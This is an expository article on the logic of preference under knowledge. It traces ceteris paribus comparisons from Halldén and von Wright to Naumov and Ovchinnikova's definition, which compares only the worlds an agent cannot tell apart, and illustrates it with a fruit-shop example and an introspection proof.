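# Preferences given what an agent knows: comparing only the worlds it cannot tell apart

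## Worlds, knowledge and rankings: what the model is made of

Preference logic studies comparisons such as "A is better than B". Epistemic logic studies what follows when someone knows something, including what else that person must know. Both are relevant when an agent has to compare options without knowing all the facts that make one better than another. *An epistemic logic of preferences* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) develops a logic for such cases. It describes the preferences as *scitis paribus*, "all known being equal", after *ceteris paribus*, "all other things being equal". They are based on comparing only those possible worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

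The running example is a shopper, Alex, on his way to buy fruit. The store sells only apples, bananas and cantaloupes, each at either its regular price or a fixed sale price. Alex knows how he would rank any fruit at any price, but he has not seen the prices yet. To work out which fruit he prefers to buy, we have to specify what the prices might be, what he knows about them, and how his ranking of outcomes bears on a choice between fruits.

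### The fruit shop as a set of worlds

Alex ranks purchases by fruit and price together, from best to worst:

| Rank | Fruit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cantaloupe | Sale |
| 2 | Apples | Sale |
| 3 | Bananas | Sale |
| 4 | Apples | Regular |
| 5 | Bananas | Regular |
| 6 | Cantaloupe | Regular |

The cantaloupe is his favourite fruit, but its regular price is so high that it comes last as well as first.

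A *possible world* is a complete way things might go. In the shop, a world consists of the prices of apples, bananas and cantaloupes, and the fruit that Alex buys. Naumov and Ovchinnikova write each world as a string of four letters. The first three give the prices in that order, with r for regular and s for sale, and the last is the initial of the fruit Alex buys. In the world rssa, apples are at the regular price, bananas and cantaloupes are on sale, and Alex buys apples. With two possible prices for each of three fruits and three possible purchases, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 worlds. Alex knows from the start whatever is true in all 24, for instance that the store sells no pears.

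The last letter stands for a purchase Alex has not yet made. It is included because he ranks purchases, and a list of prices alone would give him nothing to rank. Naumov and Ovchinnikova compare a world to a "movie" rather than a "snapshot". A single world contains Alex's arrival, his discovery of the cantaloupe price, his discovery of the apple price, and finally the purchase. We can examine what Alex knows at any point in this sequence.

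Game theory has a precedent for treating an agent's own future choice as one more unknown. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, held that on the Bayesian view probabilities should be assignable to everything, including a player's choice of a certain strategy. He described a state of the world as "a definite specification of all parameters that may be the object of uncertainty" (quoted in Frahm (2015), *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*). The fruit shop example has no probabilities, but Alex's own purchase is likewise among the things he does not yet know.

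In the model, Alex does not have to buy what he ranks highest. In one of their illustrations, Naumov and Ovchinnikova take ssrc as the actual world. Apples and bananas are on sale there, cantaloupes are not, and Alex buys a cantaloupe, the purchase he ranks lowest. Excluding such worlds as irrational would be a mistake, because it would leave nothing to compare the sensible purchases with.

### What Alex can and cannot tell apart

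The usual way to model knowledge starts from the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* illustrates this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each, and the third card stays face down. There are six worlds, one for each deal. A player who holds A cannot tell the world in which her opponent holds B from the one in which her opponent holds C. She knows that these are different worlds, and calling them "indistinguishable" means only that she lacks the information to settle which one is actual. The notation w ~ u means that the agent cannot tell w and u apart with the information it has.

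Since w ~ u means that the player has the same information in w and u, ~ is an *equivalence relation*. This means that every world is indistinguishable from itself, that if w ~ u then u ~ w, and that if w ~ u and u ~ v then w ~ v. An equivalence relation divides the set of worlds into groups that do not overlap. The group that contains the actual world is the agent's *information cell*, the set of all worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. For the first player, the six deals fall into three groups of two, one for each card she might hold. If she holds A, her cell consists of the two deals in which she holds A.

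An agent *knows* a statement φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world of its information cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives essentially this as the standard reading. The card player knows that she holds A, because she holds it in both worlds of her cell. She also knows that her opponent holds B or C, but she does not know that it is B, because that is false in one of the two worlds. Learning a fact removes from the cell the worlds in which it is false, so an agent knows more as its cell gets smaller.

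This knowledge is idealised. The actual world always lies in its own cell, so whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, since a consequence of φ is true wherever φ is. It also knows that it knows, because all the worlds in a cell share that cell, so if φ is true throughout it, Kφ is too. *A Model for Knowledge* presents such properties as fitting a perfect reasoner with perfect introspection, which humans clearly are not.

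The model can also use relations that are not equivalence relations. The textbook's next chapter, *Completeness and Complexity*, gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, although his information doesn't rule it out. If the son does take them, the actual world is missing from the worlds Fred considers possible, and Fred "knows" something false. In the shop, what Alex considers possible depends only on the price tags he has read. An equivalence relation is the natural choice when information alone determines what is possible.

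Naumov and Ovchinnikova look at Alex at three moments. He begins outside the store. On entering, he sees that cantaloupes are at the regular price. Further in, he sees that apples are on sale. The size of his information cell at each moment is simple arithmetic:

| Moment | Prices Alex knows | What still varies within the cell | Worlds in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the store | None | All three prices, the purchase | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 |
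| Just inside | Cantaloupes | Apple price, banana price, the purchase | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Further in | Cantaloupes and apples | Banana price, the purchase | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The six worlds that remain at the end are ssra, ssrb, ssrc, srra, srrb and srrc. Alex cannot tell ssra from srra because he has not seen the price of bananas, and he cannot tell srra from srrb because he has not bought anything. At this point he knows that apples are on sale, but not whether he will buy them.

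Formally, these are three separate models with the same 24 worlds and the same ranking. They differ only in which worlds Alex can tell apart. Learning a price therefore never changes his tastes, and any change in what he prefers must come from the information cell.

### The ranking of worlds

The *preference order* is the agent's strict ranking of worlds, and u ≻ v means that the agent considers u better than v. Naumov and Ovchinnikova require it to be a *strict partial order*, which means that no world is better than itself, and that if u is better than v and v is better than t, then u is better than t. Two worlds therefore cannot each be better than the other, because each would then be better than itself. The order is "partial" because some pairs may be unranked, either because the agent finds the two worlds equally good or because it cannot compare them.

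Alex buys apples at the regular price in both rssa and rsra. These worlds differ only in the price of cantaloupes, which doesn't matter to him when he isn't buying one, so he leaves them unranked. Each row of his list specifies only the fruit he buys and its price. The other two prices can vary freely, so each row covers four worlds, and the 24 worlds form six levels of four. Alex ranks any two worlds on different levels and leaves any two on the same level unranked.

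All of these are ties, but a strict order alone does not show that. Someone who could not compare two careers and someone who found them exactly equal would both leave the pair unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes models that start instead from the relation "at least as good as". In these models, two worlds tie if each is at least as good as the other, and are incomparable if neither is.

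The ranking is also the same whichever world is actual. Alex can be unsure which world he is in, but the model does not allow him to be unsure how he ranks the worlds he might be in. The ranking gives only the order of the worlds. A cantaloupe on sale ranks above apples on sale, but the model has no measure of how far above.

### From worlds to statements

So far Alex has a ranking of single worlds, but the question at the store was about fruits. The statement "Alex buys apples" is true in eight of the 24 worlds, and those eight lie on two different levels of his ranking. To rank one statement above another, he has to compare the sets of worlds in which they are true, and his ranking of single worlds does not settle how to do that. Logicians call this the *lifting problem*: how to lift a ranking of individual things to a ranking of sets of them.

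Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, recalls results by Kannai and Peleg and by Barberà and Pattanaik showing that some desirable conditions on a lifted ranking cannot hold together. Two such conditions, in simple form, are *dominance* and *strict independence*. Under dominance, a set improves when it gains an object better than all its members, and gets worse when it gains an object worse than all of them. Under strict independence, if one set is better than another, it remains better when the same new object is added to both.

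Three objects are enough to make the two principles contradict each other, though each sounds harmless. Let x be better than y, and y better than z. By dominance, {x} is better than {x, y}. Adding z to both sets gives that {x, z} is better than {x, y, z}. Also by dominance, {y, z} is better than {z}. Adding x to both sets gives that {x, y, z} is better than {x, z}, which contradicts the earlier result. So when there are three or more ranked objects, no way of lifting the ranking to all sets of them can fully satisfy both principles.

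Under the common *every–every rule*, an agent prefers φ to ψ if it ranks every world where φ is true above every world where ψ is true. If φ and ψ are both true in some world, the agent cannot prefer either one, because that world would have to rank above itself. The rule therefore avoids the contradiction, but only by giving no preference between overlapping sets such as {x} and {x, y}.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a less strict rule, the *every–some rule*. Under this rule, an agent prefers φ to ψ if for every ψ-world there is some φ-world that the agent ranks above it.

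Four worlds are enough to separate the two rules. Suppose a traveller will spend the day either at the coast or in a museum, and the day will be either sunny or rainy. Her ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. the coast in the sun
2. the museum in the sun
3. the museum in the rain
4. the coast in the rain

Does she prefer the coast to the museum? Under the every–some rule she does, because the coast in the sun lies above both museum worlds. Under the every–every rule she does not, because the coast in the rain lies below both of them. (Neither rule makes her prefer the museum, since no museum world beats the coast in the sun.)

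When there are finitely many worlds and the agent ranks them all in a line, as here, the every–some rule compares the best φ-world with the best ψ-world, while the every–every rule compares the *worst* φ-world with the best ψ-world. So the every–some rule seems right for a traveller who can choose the weather as well as the destination, and who only needs to know how good a day at the coast can get. A traveller who has to take the weather as it comes has more use for the every–every rule, because a preference under that rule guarantees that any φ-world she might end up in is better than any ψ-world she might have ended up in instead. However, under this rule she will often have no preference at all.

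The every–some rule has another defect, which appears when there is no best world. Suppose there is an infinite sequence of worlds, each better than the last, with φ true in the even-numbered worlds and ψ in the odd-numbered ones. Every ψ-world has a better φ-world, and every φ-world has a better ψ-world, so the agent prefers both φ to ψ and ψ to φ. Joseph Halpern's 1997 rule, which the encyclopedia also describes, avoids this by also requiring that no ψ-world be better than the chosen φ-world. No φ-world in the sequence meets that condition.

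Other rules fall between the two. Under the Egli–Milner rule, which Shi and Sun introduced to preference logic in 2021, φ is at least as good as ψ if every φ-world is at least as good as some ψ-world, and every ψ-world has some φ-world at least as good as it. The traveller's ranking fails this test because the coast in the rain is worse than either museum world.

If she instead likes any sunny day better than any rainy one, and in the same weather likes the coast better than the museum, her ranking from best to worst is coast in the sun, museum in the sun, coast in the rain, museum in the rain. The coast now passes the Egli–Milner test, and it passes the every–some test as before. It still fails the every–every test, because she prefers the museum in the sun to the coast in the rain.

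That last verdict is hard to accept, because this traveller would be happier at the coast in any weather. The verdict depends on comparing a sunny day with a rainy one, a choice nobody has offered her. The every–every rule can avoid such comparisons only if it applies to some, not all, worlds.

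## "All other things being equal": which things are held fixed

To conclude that the traveller prefers the coast, we have to compare only days with the same weather. Preference logicians have tried several ways of choosing which worlds to compare. The earliest theory excluded very few comparisons, and its failures explain why later theories exclude more.

### Halldén's comparison

Logicians often treat *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), by the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén, as the start of preference logic. Halldén used axioms, not possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among his axioms an expansion principle, on which p is better than q exactly when "p and not q" is better than "q and not p". Naumov and Ovchinnikova give a version in terms of worlds, in which p is better than q if each world with p and not q is at least as good as each world with q and not p.

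The extra clauses deal with worlds where both alternatives hold. Suppose someone would rather own a car than a bicycle. Under the every–every rule, this does not count as a preference, because in some worlds she owns both. Halldén's comparison leaves those worlds out and compares owning only a car with owning only a bicycle.

However, Halldén's comparison still includes all the remaining worlds. In some of them Alex buys a cantaloupe and has an incurable cancer, and in others he buys apples and is healthy. Alex therefore prefers buying a cantaloupe only if having cancer and buying a cantaloupe is at least as good as being healthy and buying apples. Naumov and Ovchinnikova object that nobody who says he prefers cantaloupes means that.

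The problem also affects ordinary choices. In a paper on automated planning, *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) consider someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. If every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, then a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours. If every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours, then the badly paid job is at least as good as the well-paid one. If both hold, the two jobs must be equally good, whatever this person thinks about giving up time for money.

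Doyle and Wellman prove that adding more such preferences doesn't help. The outcomes always fall into just three grades, depending on whether they satisfy all, some or none of the preferences. Their proof uses the every–every rule with "at least as good" in place of "better". It also applies to Halldén's comparison, because high pay and low pay never overlap, so there is nothing to leave out.

### Von Wright's answer

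In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright proposed the *ceteris paribus* principle, which compares only worlds that are alike in all other respects. Under this principle, Alex prefers a cantaloupe to apples if he prefers it both among the worlds where he has cancer and among the worlds where he does not.

A preference of this kind can hold despite apparent counterexamples. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, discuss a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The boots explain the reversal, since she still prefers the raincoat when both options include boots or neither does.

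Von Wright made the idea precise with a principle called *amplification*. Write p > q for "p is preferred to q", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". Let r be any variable that does not occur in p or q, where a variable is a letter that stands for a simple statement, such as "Alex has cancer". Then:

p > q if and only if (p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r) and (p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r).

We apply this to each of the other variables in turn. Each one doubles the number of comparisons, so with ten other variables a single preference becomes 1,024 comparisons, one for each combination of their values.

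The two preferences about jobs show how this works with only two variables, pay and hours:

| Preference | Held fixed | Better job | Worse job |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay over low pay | Long hours | High pay, long hours | Low pay, long hours |
| High pay over low pay | Short hours | High pay, short hours | Low pay, short hours |
| Short hours over long hours | High pay | High pay, short hours | High pay, long hours |
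| Short hours over long hours | Low pay | Low pay, short hours | Low pay, long hours |

By transitivity, the well-paid job with short hours is better than the badly paid job with long hours. But no row compares the well-paid job with long hours to the badly paid job with short hours, and no chain of rows connects them. So the person can rank these two jobs either way, or not at all, and keep both of her general preferences.

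### Too few variables, or too many

Von Wright took the "other things" to be all the other variables in the language. Naumov and Ovchinnikova argue that this sometimes fixes too little and sometimes too much.

Holding the other variables fixed is not enough when the language has too few variables. If they all concern fruit, none distinguishes the worlds in which Alex has cancer from those in which he is healthy, so we are back to comparing a world with a cantaloupe and cancer to one with apples and health.

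It fixes too much when one variable depends on another. Let r stand for "Alex's grocery receipt shows a cantaloupe". If we hold r fixed, we have to make two comparisons:

- Alex buys a cantaloupe and the receipt shows it, against Alex buys apples and tricks the register into charging him for a cantaloupe.
- Alex buys a cantaloupe and tricks the register into not charging him for it, against Alex buys apples and the receipt shows no cantaloupe.

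In each comparison, one purchase is honest and the other involves a trick. If Alex hates cheating, he will rank honest apples above a cantaloupe he got by a trick, so he will not count as preferring cantaloupes however much he likes them. We wanted to compare an honest cantaloupe with honest apples, but that comparison is missing because the two receipts differ.

If we left out the tricks and assumed that receipts are always accurate, no world where Alex buys a cantaloupe would agree on r with any world where he buys apples. Alex would then count as preferring cantaloupes to apples and also apples to cantaloupes, because with no pairs of worlds to compare, neither claim would have a counterexample.

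Doyle and Wellman describe a milder case, with five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose someone ranks taller above shorter and thinner above fatter, other things being equal. Nothing follows about where short and fat ranks, though we would expect it to come last. No other kind has the same height or the same weight, so neither preference compares it with anything.

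In most logics, a law remains a law when we replace a variable with any other statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that amplification cannot be combined with this rule of substitution, and the accurate receipt also explains why. If we replace r with p itself, we have to compare worlds that differ on p while holding p fixed, and there are none. Holding an accurate receipt fixed has the same result, because it shows a purchase exactly when one was made.

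The obvious way to defend von Wright against the cancer case is to add variables for health and anything else that Alex cares about. This makes the comparison sensible again, but it also means that "Alex prefers cantaloupes" could go from false to true merely because a logician added a variable to the language, with no change in Alex or the fruit. More variables also make the receipt problem more likely, because many facts, such as the weight of Alex's bag or the smell of his kitchen, depend on what he buys.

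A better answer to the receipt case is that the receipt isn't really one of the "other things", because it results from the purchase. When people say "all other things being equal", they usually mean things that don't depend on which option comes about. I think Alex would naturally read the phrase this way too, since he would happily let the receipt change with the fruit. But a list of variables doesn't specify which ones depend on others. This answer therefore keeps von Wright's idea of holding other matters fixed, but gives up his claim that the other variables are the right matters to hold fixed.

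### Choosing what to hold fixed

Doyle and Wellman give up that claim too, and make "the same, other things being equal" part of the model. For each set of statements that someone might want to compare, a *contextual equivalence* specifies an equivalence relation between worlds. Then p is at least as good as q if every world with p and not q is at least as good as every equivalent world with q and not p.

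For Alex, we could count two worlds as equivalent if he is equally healthy and equally honest in both. We can then compare a world where he is honest and has a cantaloupe with one where he is honest and has apples, even though the receipts differ. The relation can also change with the question. For example, we can hold hours fixed when we compare levels of pay, and hold pay fixed when we compare hours. The theory does not determine which relation is right for a given question, so whoever builds the model has to choose.

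Van Benthem, Girard and Roy instead put the choice into the language. They start from the *betterness modality*, here written [≻]φ, which means that φ is true in every world the agent ranks above the current one. They then add a set of statements, Γ, to hold fixed. In the version with "every", the truth condition is:

[Γ]φ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that v ≻ w and each statement in Γ has the same truth value in v as in w.

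In the world ssrc, Alex buys a cantaloupe at the regular price. The worlds where he buys one on sale are better, so [≻]"Alex does not buy a cantaloupe" is false in ssrc. If Γ contains only the statement "cantaloupes are on sale", which is false in ssrc, we look only at better worlds where it is also false. Alex buys apples or bananas in all of those worlds, so [Γ]"Alex does not buy a cantaloupe" is true in ssrc.

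When Γ is finite, the new modality adds convenience but no expressive power, as van Benthem and colleagues show. If s is the only statement in Γ, then [Γ]φ is equivalent to:

(s ∧ [≻](s → φ)) ∨ (¬s ∧ [≻](¬s → φ)).

Here ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". The formula separates the cases where s is true and where s is false in the current world, and in each case it covers only better worlds where s has the same truth value. With n statements in Γ, the formula needs one clause for each combination of truth values, so up to 2ⁿ clauses.

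We can compare two statements by applying the every–every rule separately within each group of worlds that agree on Γ. The result can depend heavily on what Γ contains. If Γ contains the three statements about which fruits are on sale, Alex has no preference for apples over bananas, because in the group where only bananas are on sale he would rather buy bananas. If Γ contains only "the fruit that Alex buys is on sale", we compare sale apples with sale bananas and regular-price apples with regular-price bananas, and he prefers apples both times. Naumov and Ovchinnikova accept that some people would understand a preference between fruits in this second way.

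In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. Van Benthem and colleagues express this by choosing a Γ that holds the other players' strategies fixed and requiring that no world in which the others act the same way is better for her. She may prefer a world in which they act differently, but that doesn't affect whether her own strategy is a best response.

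Van Benthem and colleagues can recover von Wright's principle by letting Γ contain every variable that does not occur in the two statements under comparison, but Γ then changes from one comparison to the next, and preferences may stop being transitive. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad with cheese held fixed, and salad to cheese with soup held fixed. Transitivity would require her to prefer soup to cheese with salad held fixed, so if she is having salad anyway, she should prefer soup and salad to cheese and salad. This follows if the restaurant serves soup with cheese, because she prefers soup and salad to soup and cheese, and soup and cheese to cheese and salad. But if the restaurant never serves soup with cheese, she can rank cheese and salad above soup and salad without contradicting either of her original preferences.

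### Infinite lists and circular definitions

The set Γ is often infinite. *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard 2011) gives the example of someone who prefers white wine to red, but would not prefer white wine while being beaten with an iron bar to red wine while reading on the deck. The list of things this person would want to hold fixed has no obvious end. Von Wright's rule makes Γ infinite whenever the language has infinitely many variables. When Γ is infinite, the translation into plain betterness fails because it would need infinitely long formulas.

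Naumov and Ovchinnikova raise a further difficulty. If Γ may contain every statement in the language, it may contain [Γ]p itself. To find out whether [Γ]p is true, we would have to know which worlds agree on Γ, which requires already knowing where [Γ]p is true.

This circularity can produce a contradiction with only two worlds. Suppose [Γ]p is the only statement in Γ, v is better than w, and p is false in v. No world is better than v, so [Γ]p is vacuously true in v. If [Γ]p is also true in w, the two worlds agree on Γ, so p must be true in v, but it is false there. If [Γ]p is false in w, the two worlds disagree on Γ, so there is no better world to check and [Γ]p must be true in w. So [Γ]p can be neither true nor false in w, much like the sentence "this sentence is false".

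We can avoid the contradiction by restricting what Γ may contain. Van Benthem and colleagues require each member of Γ to be less complex than the formula in which Γ appears. Seligman and Girard build the language in stages. The first stage has only variables and words such as "not" and "or", and at every later stage Γ may contain only statements from earlier stages. No statement can then occur in its own Γ. The definition therefore works even for infinite sets, but no Γ can contain every statement in the language.

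Infinite sets still cause trouble for proofs. A simplified version of Seligman and Girard's example uses a language with infinitely many variables and these claims about a world w:

- Each variable is true in w.
- Each variable is true in every world better than w.
- Some world is better than w.
- No world better than w agrees with it on all the variables.

Together the claims are contradictory. The first two stand for infinitely many claims, one for each variable. But any finite selection from the whole list is consistent, because the better world can differ from w on a variable that the selection leaves out. A proof can use only finitely many premises, so no system of ordinary proofs can derive the contradiction.

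Seligman and Girard respond with a "flexible" version, in which worlds that count as equal must agree on everything in Γ, but worlds that agree on Γ need not count as equal, since they may differ in some way that nobody listed. This version has a simple and complete set of axioms. It also seems closer to how people use the phrase, since no one who says "other things being equal" could list all the other things. For the strict version, Seligman and Girard find complete rules for some important cases, including von Wright's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the general case as an open problem in 2025.

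### Equal or normal?

"Ceteris paribus" has another common meaning, "all other things being *normal*". Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who prefers red wine to white, except with fish. If we treat a meal without fish as normal, she prefers red wine on the normality reading, and her choice with fish is an exception. The equality reading holds the food fixed, so she would count as preferring red wine only if she preferred it both with fish and without it. She does not, so she has no preference on that reading.

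We also need different information for each reading: which matters to hold fixed for the equality reading, and which circumstances are normal for the normality reading. Identifying normal circumstances usually requires a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are instead of how good. Doyle and Wellman draw the same contrast between their own theory and that of Craig Boutilier, who looked at preferences in the most normal worlds.

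Neither reading takes account of what the diner knows about her meal. If she knows fish is coming, she will prefer white wine, even if fish is unusual. If she knows meat is coming, she will prefer red. If she doesn't know which is coming, she may not have a preference yet.

### Holding fixed what the agent knows

Naumov and Ovchinnikova reject, for two reasons, a definition in which Γ is the set of all true statements of the form Kψ, "the agent knows ψ". Under this definition, we would compare only worlds that agree on those statements.

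One problem is that Γ would change from world to world. Once Alex has seen the prices of cantaloupes and apples, he knows in ssrc that apples are on sale and in rsrc that they are not. The modality [Γ] contains a specific set, so a formula that lists what Alex knows in ssrc lists the wrong things for rsrc. We can fix this by putting *every* statement of the form Kψ into Γ, whether it is true or false. The same set then works for all worlds, because two worlds agree on Γ when each of its statements has the same truth value in both.

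The other reason is circularity, since the statements of the form Kψ include K[Γ]p, which is about the agent's knowledge of the preference we are trying to define. We could exclude it by building the language in stages, for example by allowing only statements ψ that do not mention preferences, but the definition would then depend on the vocabulary again. Suppose the language has no variable for the price of cantaloupes. Just inside the store, Alex has read that price, so he can tell a world with cheap cantaloupes from one with expensive cantaloupes. Yet no Kψ in the restricted language is true in one and false in the other, so we would have to compare both kinds of world even though Alex has ruled one of them out.

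Doyle and Wellman also define a restricted comparison, which considers only outcomes that are possible given the agent's knowledge. They represent these outcomes directly as a set rather than through a list of statements, so the comparison works even if the vocabulary has gaps. This set is the same whichever world is actual, but the relation ~ gives each world its own set, the information cell. Naumov and Ovchinnikova therefore define preference in terms of ~.

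## "All known being equal": the definition and how it works

Knowledge-informed preference, written φ ▷ ψ, applies the every–every rule inside the information cell. Naumov and Ovchinnikova define it as follows:

φ ▷ ψ is true in w if and only if, for all worlds u and u′ such that w ~ u and w ~ u′, if φ is true in u and ψ is true in u′, then u ≻ u′.

The worlds the agent cannot tell apart from w form a cell. The agent prefers φ to ψ in w exactly when every world in the cell where φ is true ranks higher than every world in the cell where ψ is true, so a single exception makes φ ▷ ψ false. The world w matters only because it determines the cell. Neither world in a comparison has to be w, and what the agent ends up doing in w makes no difference.

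The worlds u and u′ agree on everything the agent knows, because whatever it knows is true throughout the cell. They may differ on anything else. This handles the grocery receipt example, which caused trouble for von Wright. Suppose Alex knows that receipts are accurate but has not bought anything yet. He doesn't know what his receipt will show, so it can vary with the fruit, and we compare a world where he buys a cantaloupe and the receipt lists a cantaloupe with a world where he buys apples and the receipt lists apples.

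The definition solves the cancer case only if Alex knows whether he has cancer. If he knows that he is healthy, his cell contains no world in which he has cancer. But if he is still waiting for a test result, it contains worlds where he has cancer and a cantaloupe, and others where he is healthy and has apples. The definition compares these worlds, just as Halldén's did, so Alex does not prefer any fruit to another, whatever the prices. To get sensible answers about fruit, we have to assume that he knows about his health or leave his health out of the model.

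The definition avoids the circularity that arose when we tried to list everything the agent knows. The statements φ and ψ may mention knowledge and preference, but each is shorter than φ ▷ ψ, so we can work out where they are true before we compare any worlds.

### Alternatives that exclude each other

As with the every–every rule in general, φ ▷ ψ is false if φ and ψ are both true in some world of the cell, because that world would have to rank above itself. So an agent can prefer φ to ψ only if it knows that they are not both true.

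The two statements may still both be true in worlds that the agent has ruled out. Take "Alex buys apples" and "Alex pays a regular price". Until Alex sees the price of apples, he might do both, so he cannot prefer one to the other. Once he has seen that apples are on sale and cantaloupes are not, he knows that he won't do both. He pays a regular price in only three worlds of his cell, srrb, ssrc and srrc, and he ranks buying apples on sale above all three, so he now prefers buying apples to paying a regular price.

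For alternatives that might both come true, such as owning a car and owning a bicycle, we can apply Halldén's comparison inside the cell: (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ▷ (ψ ∧ ¬φ).

The definition also makes φ ▷ ψ true when there are no pairs to check. Alex knows that the store sells no pears, so he doesn't buy pears in any world in his cell. He therefore counts as preferring pears to apples and apples to pears. Such a preference is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because the agent knows that φ is false or knows that ψ is false. We can exclude these cases by also requiring that, for all the agent knows, φ might be true and ψ might be true. As far as Alex knows, he might buy any of the three fruits in the store, so none of his preferences among them is vacuous.

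### The fruit shop, pair by pair

Outside the store, all 24 worlds are in one cell. There are six ways to prefer one of the three fruits to another, and for each of them we can find a pair of worlds that blocks it. The numbers in brackets are places in Alex's ranking of purchases:

| Preference | World with the first fruit | World with the second fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Apples over bananas | rssa (4) | rssb (3) |
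| Bananas over apples | ssrb (3) | ssra (2) |
| Apples over cantaloupes | sssa (2) | sssc (1) |
| Cantaloupes over apples | ssrc (6) | ssra (2) |
| Bananas over cantaloupes | sssb (3) | sssc (1) |
| Cantaloupes over bananas | ssrc (6) | ssrb (3) |

In every row, the world with the second fruit ranks higher, so Alex has no preference between any two fruits. The two worlds in each row also have the same prices, so for any preference he might claim, there are possible prices at which he would rather have the other fruit.

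Just inside the store, Alex sees that cantaloupes are at the regular price. This leaves 12 worlds, four for each fruit:

| Rank | Purchase | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Apples on sale | ssra, srra |
| 3 | Bananas on sale | ssrb, rsrb |
| 4 | Apples at the regular price | rsra, rrra |
| 5 | Bananas at the regular price | srrb, rrrb |
| 6 | Cantaloupe at the regular price | ssrc, srrc, rsrc, rrrc |

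The four apple worlds and four cantaloupe worlds make 16 pairs, and the apple world ranks higher in all of them. The same is true of bananas and cantaloupes. So Alex now prefers apples to cantaloupes and bananas to cantaloupes.

He still doesn't prefer apples to bananas, because the apple world ranks higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs. In the other four, such as rsra and rsrb, he buys apples at the regular price in one world and bananas on sale in the other. He doesn't prefer bananas to apples either, because ssrb ranks below ssra.

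Further in, he sees that apples are on sale. Only two apple worlds and two banana worlds remain, so we have four pairs to check:

| Apple world | Banana world | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| ssra | ssrb | 2 and 3 |
| ssra | srrb | 2 and 5 |
| srra | ssrb | 2 and 3 |
| srra | srrb | 2 and 5 |

The apple world ranks higher every time, so Alex prefers apples to bananas. He still doesn't know the price of bananas, but it can no longer affect the comparison. If apples had been at the regular price, rsra and rsrb would have stayed in his cell, and he would still have had no preference between the two fruits.

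Even in ssrc, where Alex buys a cantaloupe, he prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cantaloupes. So φ ▷ ψ describes how he compares the options given what he knows, not which one he will take.

### Why Alex knows what he prefers

Whenever an agent has a knowledge-informed preference, it knows that it does. In symbols, if φ ▷ ψ is true, so is K(φ ▷ ψ). This law is called *introspection of preference*, and its proof is only a few lines long.

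Suppose φ ▷ ψ is true in w, and let w′ be any world that the agent cannot tell apart from w. We show that φ ▷ ψ is also true in w′. Take any φ-world u and any ψ-world u′ in the cell of w′. Since w ~ w′ and w′ ~ u, we have w ~ u, and likewise w ~ u′. Both u and u′ are therefore in the cell of w, where every φ-world ranks above every ψ-world, so u ≻ u′. Hence φ ▷ ψ is true in w′.

An agent that lacks such a preference also knows that it lacks it. If φ ▷ ψ is false in w, then the cell of w contains a φ-world u that does not rank above some ψ-world u′ in the same cell, and this pair blocks the preference. Any world w′ with w ~ w′ has the same cell, so the same pair blocks the preference there too. For example, when Alex is just inside the store, rsra and rsrb block a preference for apples over bananas in all 12 worlds of his cell, so he knows that he has no such preference yet.

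Naumov and Ovchinnikova include only the positive form among their axioms, but the negative form follows from it and the usual laws of knowledge. Suppose the agent does not prefer φ to ψ. Then it doesn't know that it prefers φ to ψ, since whatever it knows is true. By negative introspection, an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it, so this agent knows that it doesn't know of such a preference. It also knows that it would know of the preference if it had one, so it can conclude that it does not prefer φ to ψ.

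An agent's preferences can still differ between worlds, consistent with these proofs. Once Alex has read the prices of cantaloupes and apples, he prefers apples to bananas in ssrc but not in rsrc. He can tell those two worlds apart, so the difference doesn't make him unsure of his preference.

### Other definitions with the same property

The proofs used very little of the definition. If a statement's truth in w depends only on the agent's cell in w and on things that are the same in all worlds, such as the ranking, then the statement has the same truth value in every world in a given cell. The agent therefore knows whether it is true.

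Knowledge also behaves this way, since whether an agent knows a statement depends on the agent's cell. *Knowing the Model* (2016) proves that an agent's knowledge of a statement is the same throughout a cell even in a more general model, where a statement can be true throughout the cell without the agent knowing it.

Happiness can work the same way. Azimipour and Naumov (2021), in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, use models with the same ingredients and define being happy about φ by three conditions:

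- The agent knows φ.
- Every world where φ is true ranks above every world where φ is false.
- There is some world where φ is false.

The last condition prevents anyone from being happy that 2 + 2 = 4. The definition compares worlds outside the cell as well as inside it, but the ranking of those worlds is fixed, so whether an agent is happy about something still doesn't vary within a cell.

In their example, Sanaz mails Pavel a gift and he mails back a thank-you note, but either may get lost. Both rank every world where the gift arrives above every world where it doesn't. Suppose the gift arrives and the note gets lost. Pavel is happy that the gift arrived, and he knows that he is. Sanaz cannot tell this world from one where the gift got lost, so she is not happy that it arrived, and she knows that she isn't. But she doesn't know that Pavel is happy, because his happiness depends on his cell,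 not hers.

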